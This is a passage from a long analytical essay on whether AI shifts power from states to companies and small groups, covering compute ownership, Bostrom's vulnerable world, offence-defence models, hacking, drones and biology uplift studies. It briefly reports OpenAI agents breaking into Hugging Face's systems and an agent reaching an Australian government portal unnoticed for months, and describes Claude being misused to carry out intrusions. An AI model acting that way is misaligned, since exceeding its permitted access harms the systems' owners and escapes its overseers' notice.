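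The best capability has not become cheap in the same way. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored no more than three points higher than Kimi K3 but cost about three times as much per task. Some capability is also restricted to approved buyers. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as its public flagship but with fewer safeguards on hacking and biology, mainly to organisations that pass its checks. The American and British government testers of Kimi K3 ran the American closed models with their safeguards off, so those governments could use abilities that the companies withheld from ordinary customers.

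### Who owns the computing

Anyone can download Amazon's Ergo, but its roughly 1.1 trillion parameters would fill more than a terabyte of memory at one byte each, and few people own a machine with that much. Smaller models can run on ordinary computers. Epoch's researchers found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. But someone with one card can run only one copy or a few at once.

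The amount of computing available affects what a model can do as well as how many copies can work at once. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour hacking tasks when it could use two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each, and 10.5-hour tasks when it could use ten million. Repeated attempts also help. If Kimi K3 really has a one in ten chance of completing the network attack, and nobody notices the failures, ten independent attempts would give it a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

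Cheaper computing does not change who has more of it. Suppose a fraud ring spends $10,000 a month on AI, the agency chasing it spends $10 million, and a task costs $1. The agency can do a thousand times as many tasks as the ring. If the price falls to 10 cents, both can do ten times as many as before, and the agency's lead is still a thousand to one. But that lead helps less when the agency has many targets to defend. If it has to protect 2,000 government systems equally, it can spend only $5,000 a month on each, while the ring can spend all of its $10,000 attacking one.

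Private companies own most of the large clusters. In 2025, Konstantin Pilz and his colleagues assembled data on 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of the total computing power had risen from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent. Three-quarters of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The largest cluster they found was Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 AI chips and belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. Its hardware cost about $7 billion, and the price of the leading cluster had been doubling every year.

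Smaller customers can rent computing power, mostly from the same few owners. *Architectures of AI* (Hammond-Errey, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure. Renting lets a small company or a small country use machines it could never afford to buy, but the owner can close the account. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, and that demand for tokens still seems to be growing much faster than supply. When there isn't enough computing power for everyone, the owners decide which customers to serve first.

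Developing a frontier model costs far more than copying one. Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the leading models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Their estimates leave out most of the experiments a company runs before it decides what to train. In 2024, DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, also excluding earlier research. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they are consistent with several dozen companies being able to afford to follow the few that can afford to lead.

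The leaders may also be further ahead than the public figures show. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems are first used inside the companies that build them. If a company uses a model privately for three months before selling it, followers four months behind its public models are seven months behind the models its staff use. In the earlier table, those extra three months reduce followers from half of the leader's level to 30 per cent.

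Stix and colleagues worry most about companies using such models to automate AI research. A company with a better model would do research faster and so get a still better model, which they call a "winner takes all" dynamic. They think this could reduce the incentive to sell the best models at all. So far, competition among American companies has instead encouraged them to sell their best models, and in November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days. The steady lag on public tests also gives little sign of a runaway leader, although such a lead would be hardest to see on those tests.

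### Money and the ability to reorganise

An organisation that gets a technology must also be able to use it well. The American political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far an organisation has to change its recruitment, training and habits to use it well. He called this adoption-capacity theory. The amount of money needed depends partly on whether civilian industry is already making the parts cheaper.

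An expensive innovation that fits existing habits favours powers that are already rich. A cheap one that demands a new way of working favours younger organisations, which have less to unlearn. Suicide bombing, for example, costs very little, but the Provisional IRA, which had years of experience with other methods, never took it up in the way that al-Qaeda did. Few succeed in adopting an innovation that is both expensive and disruptive, such as aircraft carriers. Britain built the first carriers, but the United States and Japan did more to work out how to fight with them.

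Horowitz measured an organisation's readiness to change by its age, how narrowly it defines its main task and how much it spends on experiments, among other things. These measures are imperfect because an army that adopts a weapon well will look flexible afterwards, so researchers may end up explaining every success by a flexibility that nobody noticed beforehand. AI is also harder to classify than an aircraft carrier. Horowitz later compared it to electricity rather than to a weapon, a comparison that *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) takes up. Electricity had thousands of uses, and each needed a different amount of money and reorganisation.

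The theory still explains a good deal. Training a frontier model costs so much that only very rich companies and a few states can do it. A gang of five can use an open model for fraud with little money and hardly any reorganisation, and can change its methods over a weekend. A police force that wants to respond has to run a tender, check whether courts will accept the evidence and train its officers.

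Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI makes the same point in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, saying that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The article also has a counterexample, in which Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face is a young technology company full of people who work with AI, so Horowitz would expect it to adapt faster than a hospital. How quickly an organisation adapts may matter more than whether it is attacking or defending.

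Most governments adopt AI slowly, at least outside their intelligence services. American federal agencies reported about 1,200 possible or actual uses of AI in 2022, but that count is a poor measure of benefit, because an agency can list a project without changing how anybody works. If AI capability doubles every four months and a purchase takes two years, capability will have doubled six times before the agency's staff start using what it bought. With delays that long, even a government with unlimited money would gain little from the best model.

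### Do powerful companies count as diffusion?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are non-state actors, so any power they take from governments is diffusion by Nye's definition. There are also very few of them, so for everyone else the same change is concentration. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe AI as spreading and concentrating power at once, as does *AI World Order* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and both labels are correct here. To judge the effect on a state's power to keep order, it is more useful to ask whether the state can still make these companies obey.

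The British East India Company destroyed the Bengal rulers' monopoly on force but left Britain's intact. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) discusses the Company, which had its own army and collected taxes. Britain could control the Company when it chose to, and Parliament took away its territories in 1858. The rulers of Bengal had no such remedy.

Singh and Reuel argue that states and AI companies strengthen each other about as readily as they fight. A government can subsidise a company or give it priority access to chips and electricity, but it can also fine the company, break it up or cut off its electricity. The company may supply the state with surveillance and weapons, or it may lobby, refuse orders and threaten to move abroad. Their cases come from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia, all of which have unusual leverage.

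In early 2026 a dispute with Anthropic tested how much leverage the American government has. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already running on the classified networks of the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, under a contract worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry.

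On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, which kept the company out of the department's contracts while the case continued.

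Anthropic defied the state for a few weeks, but it could only refuse to sell. It could not stop the department from buying elsewhere, and when it sought protection, it got it from a court, which is part of the same state. The government depended on Anthropic to some extent, since Hegseth allowed up to six months to phase Claude out. That dependence would have been much more serious if competing AI companies had not given the government other suppliers.

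People who worry about a weak state will dislike a private company setting limits on an elected government's army. Those more worried about a despotic state may be relieved that a supplier could say no to mass surveillance, but troubled by how quickly the government found another supplier.

Australia was in a much weaker position. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government portal, and the government heard about it only in September. If OpenAI knew earlier, it could choose when a foreign government found out. If it did not, neither the company nor the government noticed for about three months where the agent had gone. The incident does not show that the agent controlled the portal or that OpenAI meant to challenge Australia. Australia can prosecute companies and restrict their business inside its borders, but it cannot inspect a training run in California without American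 or corporate help.

Hammond-Errey, writing from Australia before the incident, argued that technology companies were becoming national security actors and that smaller states would lose independence, even in decisions about going to war. A company could withdraw a service during a conflict, offer help on conditions or support the other side. Much of her argument is hypothetical, but there is at least one real case. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and Ukraine had no other supplier that could replace Starlink.

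Srivastava and Bullock doubt that companies will replace states. They expect governments to seek control over AI while also depending on private AI to do their own work. A French government commission they quote was gloomier, writing that in AI "public power appears largely outmatched". France is outmatched only in the narrow sense that it can't build or run the best models without chips and cloud services from others. It is still a rich country with nuclear weapons, and it can arrest the head of any company who enters its territory.

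### Who gains on whom

AI makes powerful capabilities cheap, at least a few months after they first appear. Whether private groups benefit faster than states do depends on which groups and states one compares.

The leading AI companies gain power relative to almost everyone else. They get the newest models first, have the most computing power to run them, and are used to reorganising around new software. Their own governments can still coerce them, and the US government has ample power over American companies. Governments could lose that power, even without a change in the law or an open conflict, if the companies come to do most of the government's work.

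The United States and China gain power relative to other states because they have access to the best models and most of the computing power. They should also gain power relative to domestic challengers wherever they use these resources. The obstacle to using them is organisational and could be large. For example, an intelligence agency may have the newest model within days while a county court still uses software from 2010.

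AI makes small groups and criminals much more capable in absolute terms. In 2026 they can do things that only specialists could do in 2024, and they can do more each year. They are becoming stronger relative to hospitals, town councils and small firms, which adapt slowly, but probably weaker relative to the best-equipped intelligence agencies. The public evidence about those agencies is poor. How much violence small groups could add depends on much besides software.

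Poor states with few skilled officials are the most likely to lose their lead over rebels and smugglers. They can download the same open models as these groups, which gives them more than closed models alone would have. But they have more territory to guard, their offices work more slowly, and they own little computing power and rent the rest from foreign companies they cannot punish.

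## Could AI give small groups violence on a scale that only states could muster?

In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The sect had also tried to make biological weapons, apparently without killing anyone. It had tens of thousands of followers, trained scientists and a great deal of money, but it lacked the skill to cause the mass death it wanted. If AI could supply that skill, a similar group might need far fewer scientists and much less money.

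### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't uninvent things. Bostrom thinks humanity has drawn no black ball so far, and that this is due more to luck than to care.

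Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's main example of that luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the weapon. He imagines a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. If a government closed its physics departments, scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and if it confiscated glass and batteries, people would hide some. Extortionists, nihilists and people who only wanted to see what would happen would then destroy many cities.

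The hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

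- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Some of the dangers he describes don't involve small groups. Two nuclear powers might each gain by striking first, millions of people might each add a little to a much worse form of global warming, or an experiment might go catastrophically wrong by accident. Small groups matter where a technology makes mass destruction too easy, which can happen in two ways. If anyone could make a city-destroying bomb in a kitchen, hundreds of people acting separately would probably do enough damage together. A pathogen that could kill billions from a single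 release might be a black ball even if it took five semi-skilled people a year to make, because only one team would have to succeed.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It is very hard to test, because a century without a black ball wouldn't rule out drawing one the next year. Under the hypothesis, the black ball need not be AI. AI could matter by making some other weapon easier to build, so that a few determined amateurs could do what once took Aum's scientists.

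### Ten willing people

An invented example shows how much such a change could matter. Suppose that 10 million people use a powerful AI model and one in a million of them, or ten people, is willing to carry out a mass killing. If 1 per cent of people are able to do it, the expected number of attackers is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent. If the model raises that share to 50 per cent, the expected number is 5, and at least one attacker is almost certain. The authorities would then have to stop 98 per cent of attackers to bring the expected number back to 0.1.

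Nobody became more violent in this example. The calculation does assume, however, that willingness and ability are independent, so that a would-be killer is as likely as anyone else to be a competent engineer. Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption about willing people | Expected attackers before AI | Expected attackers with AI | Share to stop to return to the old level |
|---|---|---|---|
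| As skilled as everyone else (1% able, then 50%) | 0.1 | 5 | 98% |
| Less skilled (0.1% able, then 20%) | 0.01 | 2 | 99.5% |
| More skilled (20% able, then 60%) | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| As skilled as everyone else, but easy tools triple their number | 0.1 | 15 | 99.3% |

AI that supplies skill would add more danger if most violent people are unskilled, because their lack of skill has kept the world safer than the first row suggests. AI changes less if most of them are already skilled, since the world has then been more dangerous all along.

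The evidence is mixed on whether people with technical skills turn to terrorism. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that about 44 per cent of the Islamist radicals whose degree subject they could trace had studied engineering, several times the share they would have expected. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at an American army laboratory. But people with valuable skills usually have more to lose, and most terrorists use guns, knives, vehicles or simple bombs.

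The last row of the table reflects the further possibility that willingness to commit violence depends on how much effort it takes. Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, writes in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) that AI lowers the bar for "non-technical and relatively uncommitted people" to build things, and he expects it to do the same for violence. A plot that takes two years loses people who calm down, quarrel or confide in somebody who calls the police, and a plot that takes a weekend gives them less time to do so. However, a person who asks a company's model for help leaves a record with the company, unlike someone reading an old textbook. A person running an open-weight model at home leaves no such record, though the best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones.

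### Preventive policing

A fine cannot deter a person who doesn't mind dying, however certain the punishment, so the remedy that worked on Anna and Ben fails here. Bostrom considers four others. He thinks stopping all technological development would be hopeless and extremely harmful, though he supports slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective technology. Changing people's motives wouldn't help much. Suppose the number of willing people needed to devastate civilisation with a new technology could be anywhere from one to 100,000, with equal weight on each tenfold range. Halving the number of willing people covers only 0.3 of those five ranges, so it would avert disaster in about 6 per cent of cases. Stopping 98 per cent of them would avert it in about a third of cases.

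That leaves much stronger global governance and what Bostrom calls preventive policing, the ability to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. His example is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and refers suspicious cases to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output. Cameras and computing have been getting cheaper, so he thinks such a system may soon be affordable.

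False alarms would be a serious problem. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were ten plotters among 10 million people, the system could still wrongly imprison no more than about one innocent person in 10,000. Few methods of predicting behaviour are nearly that accurate, although watching someone assemble a weapon should be more reliable than guessing from what he reads.

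Timing makes the choice harder. A government that waited until a black ball appeared would need years to build a surveillance system and might have only days. If it built the system in advance and left it mostly switched off, a later government could switch it on for its own purposes, a risk Bostrom calls turnkey totalitarianism. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone sees the data, but admits that he doesn't know how well this would work. He concludes only that the risk of a black ball is one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and does not claim that it outweighs the dangers, which he mostly leaves aside.

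More targeted measures would reduce some of the risk. Bostrom mentions background checks in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA so that fewer people own the machines that make it. These measures work when the dangerous step requires something rare, as building a nuclear bomb does, but they would not stop someone from making a weapon out of common materials such as glass and batteries.

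### Many-to-many threats

Four years before Bostrom's paper, Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the national security website Lawfare, and Gabriella Blum, a Harvard law professor, published *The Future of Violence* (2015), about what happens to the state when anyone can attack anyone from anywhere. They described "many-to-many threats" created by networked computers, biotechnology and robotics, and asked whether these technologies might leave the state, Hobbes's Leviathan, too weak to keep order among many smaller but newly powerful actors.

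They still saw a role for states. According to American University's *Book Review*, they thought only states had both the ability to disrupt and deter attacks and a reason to cooperate across borders. They wanted governments to have wider surveillance powers, makers of dangerous components to build in safety features, and the law to make software companies liable for some of the harm their products allow. In Harvard Law School's *Power and Peril to the People*, Blum also raised the possibility of a multinational police force.

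Bostrom accepts that heavy surveillance would take away some of people's freedom. Wittes and Blum reject the idea that more security must mean less liberty. Airport screening is intrusive, but it lets people fly without fear, just as Rome's patrols let travellers use its roads without fear. Blum said she was comfortable with bounded surveillance if it protected her from "lots of Little Brothers" who answered to nobody. They are right that the least free countries are not the most secure, but free countries are usually richer too, so the comparison can't show that freedom makes people safe. The airport example applies best to checks that people can see and whose purpose they know. A secret database of everyone's phone calls gives them less reason to feel free.

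*The Future of Violence* argued that if a technology gives humanity new abilities, some people will certainly use them for evil. One reviewer accepted this but doubted that the capacity for evil would outgrow the capacity for good. Pringle, reviewing the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, thought that the same technologies might produce super-empowered states as well as individuals. These objections depend on what happens when attackers and defenders both improve.

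### When both sides get stronger

The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking successfully relative to the cost of preventing the attack. Writers often express it as a fixed ratio, for example that an attacker must spend three dollars for every dollar the defender spends. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that the ratio can change as both sides invest more, even if both increase their spending in the same proportion.

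Their simplest model concerns hidden flaws in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker and defender each find *x* of them at random, and the defender patches every flaw it finds. The attacker can then expect to have *x*(1 − *x*/100) flaws it can still exploit. The third column adds a case that is not in their model, in which the defender patches only half of the flaws it finds.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender patches all it finds | Usable flaws if it patches half |
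|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If the defender patches every flaw it finds, better tools help the attacker at first, because the two sides seldom find the same flaws. Beyond 50, they help the defender, who by then has found most of the flaws. If the defender patches only half the flaws it finds, better tools help the attacker throughout. An AI model that helps everyone find flaws could therefore make a well-run software company safer and a badly run hospital less safe.

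Garfinkel and Dafoe add that if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. But their model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, which is unrealistic while programmers keep writing code. It also counts flaws instead of break-ins, and although nine usable flaws are far fewer than 25, an attacker may need only one.

The same pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion, where attackers can exploit gaps in the defense when both forces are small, but a large enough defending force leaves no gaps. The king with 1,000 riflemen can post only ten in each of his 100 villages, so a lord with 50 riflemen can outnumber the guards in any village he chooses. If both forces become five times as large, but only about 50 men per side can usefully fight in one village, the king can put 50 in each and the lord can no longer gain superior numbers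 by choosing where to attack.

Missiles are different, because defenders can rarely block every path through the air. If each interceptor works half the time and the defender fires two at every missile, a quarter of the missiles get through. An average of 2.5 get through when the attacker fires 10, and 25 when it fires 100, so the attacker gains steadily as both arsenals grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe were unsure about swarms of drones, which might be able to hover around a target and block every approach. They left pathogens and most forms of terrorism to later work.

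### Hacking

The most evidence of real misuse is in hacking. Besides the thefts from the Mexican government, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. In November 2025 it described a campaign against about 30 organisations by a group it linked to the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude's output sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work.

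Companies see only misuse of their own products, and they choose which cases to publish. Controlled tests avoid both problems. AISI reported in December 2025 that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks on average, compared with about a tenth in early 2024. It also reported that a model had, for the first time in its tests, completed tasks that normally require a person with more than ten years' experience. By mid-2026 even an open model, Kimi K3, had completed AISI's simulated network attack once.

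Defenders have been using the same kind of model. In August 2025 seven teams competed in the final of a contest organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency, to build systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. Together the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. An attacker whose tools found the same 54 planted flaws would have had 11 unrepaired ones left to exploit, while an attacker who found 54 of the 63 at random could have expected about 17. Few offices with old software have conditions for repair as good as those in the contest.

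Very few hacks kill people. In 2024 criminals disabled a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later said the delay in testing had contributed to a patient's death. Economic disruption is much more common. In 2021, before capable AI models were available, a criminal group attacked Colonial Pipeline and temporarily disrupted fuel supplies on the American east coast, as Brookings' *Cascading chaos* (2022) describes. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the FBI later recovered roughly half.

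A ransomware attack on Costa Rica in 2022 came closer to a contest between a gang and a state. The group Conti hit about 30 public bodies, shut down tax and customs systems for weeks and urged citizens to overthrow the government. The president declared a national emergency and refused to pay. Conti severely reduced the state's capacity but did not gain control of any district. No uprising followed, and the group broke up soon afterwards.

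### Drones

Armed groups have taken up drones quickly. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a research body based in Sydney, counted 91 non-state groups that carried out at least one drone attack in 2023, up from six in 2018. Brookings cited 440 known cases of drone use by non-state actors as of 2022, including Islamic State's bombing of a residential complex in Iraq and drug cartels' transport of narcotics and crude bombs. Neither count includes how many people the drones killed or how many of the drones used AI, and most of the early drones needed a human pilot.

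Fishman expects AI to change this, and thinks terrorists will find imperfect autonomous weapons easier to use than armies will. An army worries about wasting an expensive weapon and about the political consequences of hitting the wrong people. A group that attacks civilians may not much care which civilians it hits, so cheap drones and ordinary open models may be good enough. He expects such attacks within the next few years.

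Much of the debate is about the most destructive things the best AI could make possible. Fishman thinks it neglects the incompetent people whom AI makes passable. He calls raising this floor of ability "as revolutionary as" removing the ceiling. His comparison with the Kalashnikov supports him, since a cheap rifle changed many wars without killing more people per shot than earlier weapons. Fishman co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, which he discloses. He also notes that terrorists were slow to adopt social media. In 2007 he and his colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda used it so little, and three years later the group was using it in earnest.

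A second argument about drones is that distance from the front no longer keeps bases and power stations fairly safe, as governments have long assumed it does. Sims (2026) makes this argument in The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, recalling the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's observation that an attack weakens as it moves deeper into enemy country. Russia's size, for example, helped to defeat Napoleon. On 1 June 2025, however, Ukraine used drones hidden in cargo trucks to hit Russian bombers as far away as Siberia. The drones flew partly on their own and had been trained to recognise the aircraft's weak points. On 13 June Israel used drones launched from inside Iran to destroy radars and missile sites just before its bombers arrived.

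Both attackers were states. Ukraine's operation used 117 drones and, according to its president, took more than eighteen months to prepare. The drones were relatively cheap, but smuggling them in, learning where the aircraft stood and keeping the plan secret took an intelligence service. AI may make some of that work easier, but neither operation is evidence that a small group could do the same. Still, both show that distance gives less protection than it did, and a group could attack an unguarded power station with much less preparation than Ukraine needed.

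In a thought experiment, Sims expects weak states to lose control of some regions to warlords or companies, while stronger ones adapt through much heavier surveillance. Myanmar provides some evidence on the first prediction. In October 2023 an alliance of rebel groups began an offensive in the north-east, using large numbers of commercial drones to drop explosives on army posts, and within months it had taken many towns. The army then bought drones and jamming equipment, mostly from China, and by 2025 it was retaking some of the towns. Chinese pressure on the rebels also helped the army.

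The rebels in Myanmar had thousands of trained fighters who could move into a post once its defenders had fled. Drones helped an existing army take territory for a while. A group of ten with the same drones could have killed the defenders of one post but could not have occupied a town.

### Biology

A pathogen is the most likely way for a handful of people to kill millions, so most of the concern about AI and mass killing centres on biology. AI already helps beginners a good deal in written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using AI models with novices using only the ordinary internet on sets of computer-based problems relevant to biological weapons. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to over 17 per cent with it. The study's description of this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence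 interval 2.63 to 6.87) is based on an odds ratio. In plain percentages, the novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often.

The benefit depended on the task. On one coding exercise, novices with AI scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.17 for those without it. On long written answers about virology, the group with AI did no better, scoring 0.53 against 0.58 for those without it.

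Laboratory work differs from answering questions because cells die and samples get contaminated for reasons that a beginner can't identify. Earlier studies of practical work had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a much larger randomised trial by Hong and colleagues. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned some of them access to AI models, while the rest had only the internet. They registered their analysis plan before they knew which results belonged to which group.

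Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a gap that could be due to chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a modest reduction, no change, or a large increase.

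The trial is good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about small improvements, because so few people finished in either group that even a doubling of the completion rate might have gone unnoticed. It also tested novices working alone. A group like Aum would have money, more time and some scientific training, and might get more from the same models. Newer models may also help more, although better answers alone will not improve anyone's manual skill in the lab.

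The two studies suggest that AI has so far reduced the shortage of knowledge more than the shortage of practical skill. If a mass killing requires both, and practical skill is scarcer, even perfect advice will only slightly increase the share of willing people who are able to carry one out. The rise from 1 to 50 per cent in the invented example is far larger than the laboratory trial found. But a much smaller rise would still be alarming if an attack could kill millions. With ten willing people, a rise from 1 to 3 per cent would triple the expected number of attackers.

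### Killing people and holding territory

A state can suffer mass killing without losing territory, or the reverse. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349, but the crown kept control throughout, and in June 1349 it ordered surviving labourers to work for their old wages. Mass death therefore does not automatically end a government's rule, though a pandemic on that scale might do more damage to a government today because a modern economy depends on many more specialists.

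The Afghan state collapsed in 2021 with comparatively little killing in its last weeks. The government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, while most estimates put the Taliban at around 75,000 fighters. Many government units surrendered or went home because they no longer expected anyone to pay, supply or support them. The state depended on its staff in the way Weber described. A technology could end a state's control of territory in the same way if it made the police and army expect their side to lose.

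A group that takes over from a state also needs people. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, found in 1995 that difficult campaigns to pacify a population had often required about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate, a town of 50,000 would need 1,000. A group of 50 could control the town only if most residents accepted its rule or if machines did the work of the other 950, and no armed group has yet policed a town with machines.

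Most of the evidence on AI therefore concerns killing, theft and disruption. The biological trials concern only killing, and the hacking cases mainly concern state capacity. Myanmar's war is the only case here in which a cheap new weapon helped a non-state group take and hold towns, and that group already had an army.

Sims's argument about legitimacy could connect the two dangers. He argues that people accept a state's authority partly because it keeps them safe, so repeated attacks that it can't prevent will erode that acceptance. A single attack can have the opposite effect. President Bush's approval rating rose from 51 per cent to 90 per cent in the two weeks after 11 September 2001.

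Northern Ireland is an example of a longer campaign. From 1969 the Irish Republican Army and local residents kept the police out of parts of Derry and Belfast, where many people no longer trusted them. In July 1972 the British army sent in more than 20,000 soldiers and retook these areas within hours, but the bombings and shootings went on for another quarter of a century.

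## Could AI weaken taxation, courts and public administration?

A state can keep its territory and still lose the ability to do ordinary work such as collecting taxes, deciding lawsuits and inspecting factories. The policy writer Samuel Hammond argued in three essays for FAI in 2023 that AI could cause this. The first essay begins with a thought experiment in which everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. Wearers might notice a friend's tumour early, but nobody would have any privacy.

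Hammond thinks society could respond in three ways. People could change their norms and get used to being seen. They could adapt, with lead underwear and thicker walls. Or the government could restrict the glasses, which would take many inspectors. He doubts that everyone would agree not to use them, because each person gains by wearing a pair whatever the others do, much as Anna and Ben each gained by attacking.

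The glasses stand for AI, which can already detect people's bodies from Wi-Fi signals and recognise a person by their walk. Hammond expects dangerous misuse to be rare, but thinks a few offenders could lead to rules for everybody. More shared places would then work like airports, where people accept a search in order to enter.

### Why states do some jobs themselves

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy everything from one another by contract. He answered that contracts cost money to negotiate and check, so a company does a job itself when that is cheaper than managing a contractor. The second FAI essay applies this to governments. People who suffer from a factory's smoke could bargain with its owner, but having a government tax the smoke is usually cheaper. If AI could bargain and check compliance for almost nothing, people might need the government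 for fewer jobs.

Easier monitoring can also make a state larger. Hammond cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the United States between 1817 and 1905. As railways and telegraph lines spread, politicians could monitor distant officials, and the federal bureaucracy grew. Hammond leaves open whether AI will do the same, but he gives two reasons to expect liberal governments to lose ground to private organisations, which adopt AI faster and face fewer legal limits. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, the American constitution would still let an accused person refuse the test, but it would not stop most private organisations from requiring one.

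The legal argument is weaker outside the United States. European privacy law binds companies too, and since February 2025 the EU has banned most uses of AI to read employees' emotions. Even in the United States, government agencies have bought personal data from brokers when collecting it themselves might have required a warrant.

In the third FAI essay, Hammond expects people to move much of their lives into "walled gardens", such as private schools, gated towns and arbitration services. His model is ride-hailing. He writes that taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years, and that control passed from a public commission to competing apps. But taxi owners lost far more than the city government did. The same commission licenses New York's Uber drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum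 pay for their drivers.

Coase's theory also doesn't predict whether AI will lead governments to do more work themselves or contract more of it out. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, give a simple rule for clients who buy legal work that also applies to a town that needs building inspections. Suppose an inspection department costs $30,000 a year plus $200 per inspection, and a contractor charges $500 per inspection. The town saves $300 on each inspection it does itself, so having its own department pays off above 100 inspections a year. If AI halves the fixed cost and the contractor's price stays the same, the threshold falls to 50. If the contractor also uses AI and cuts its price to $350, the threshold returns to 100. If the price falls to $300, the threshold rises to 150, and more towns would hire the contractor than before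 AI.

Cheaper expertise has not yet moved much American legal work between the legal industry and other employers. Zhang and colleagues found that 29.0 per cent of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal industry in 2024, up from 28.7 per cent in 2019. This is an early test, because in October 2026 the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in one demanding legal benchmark.

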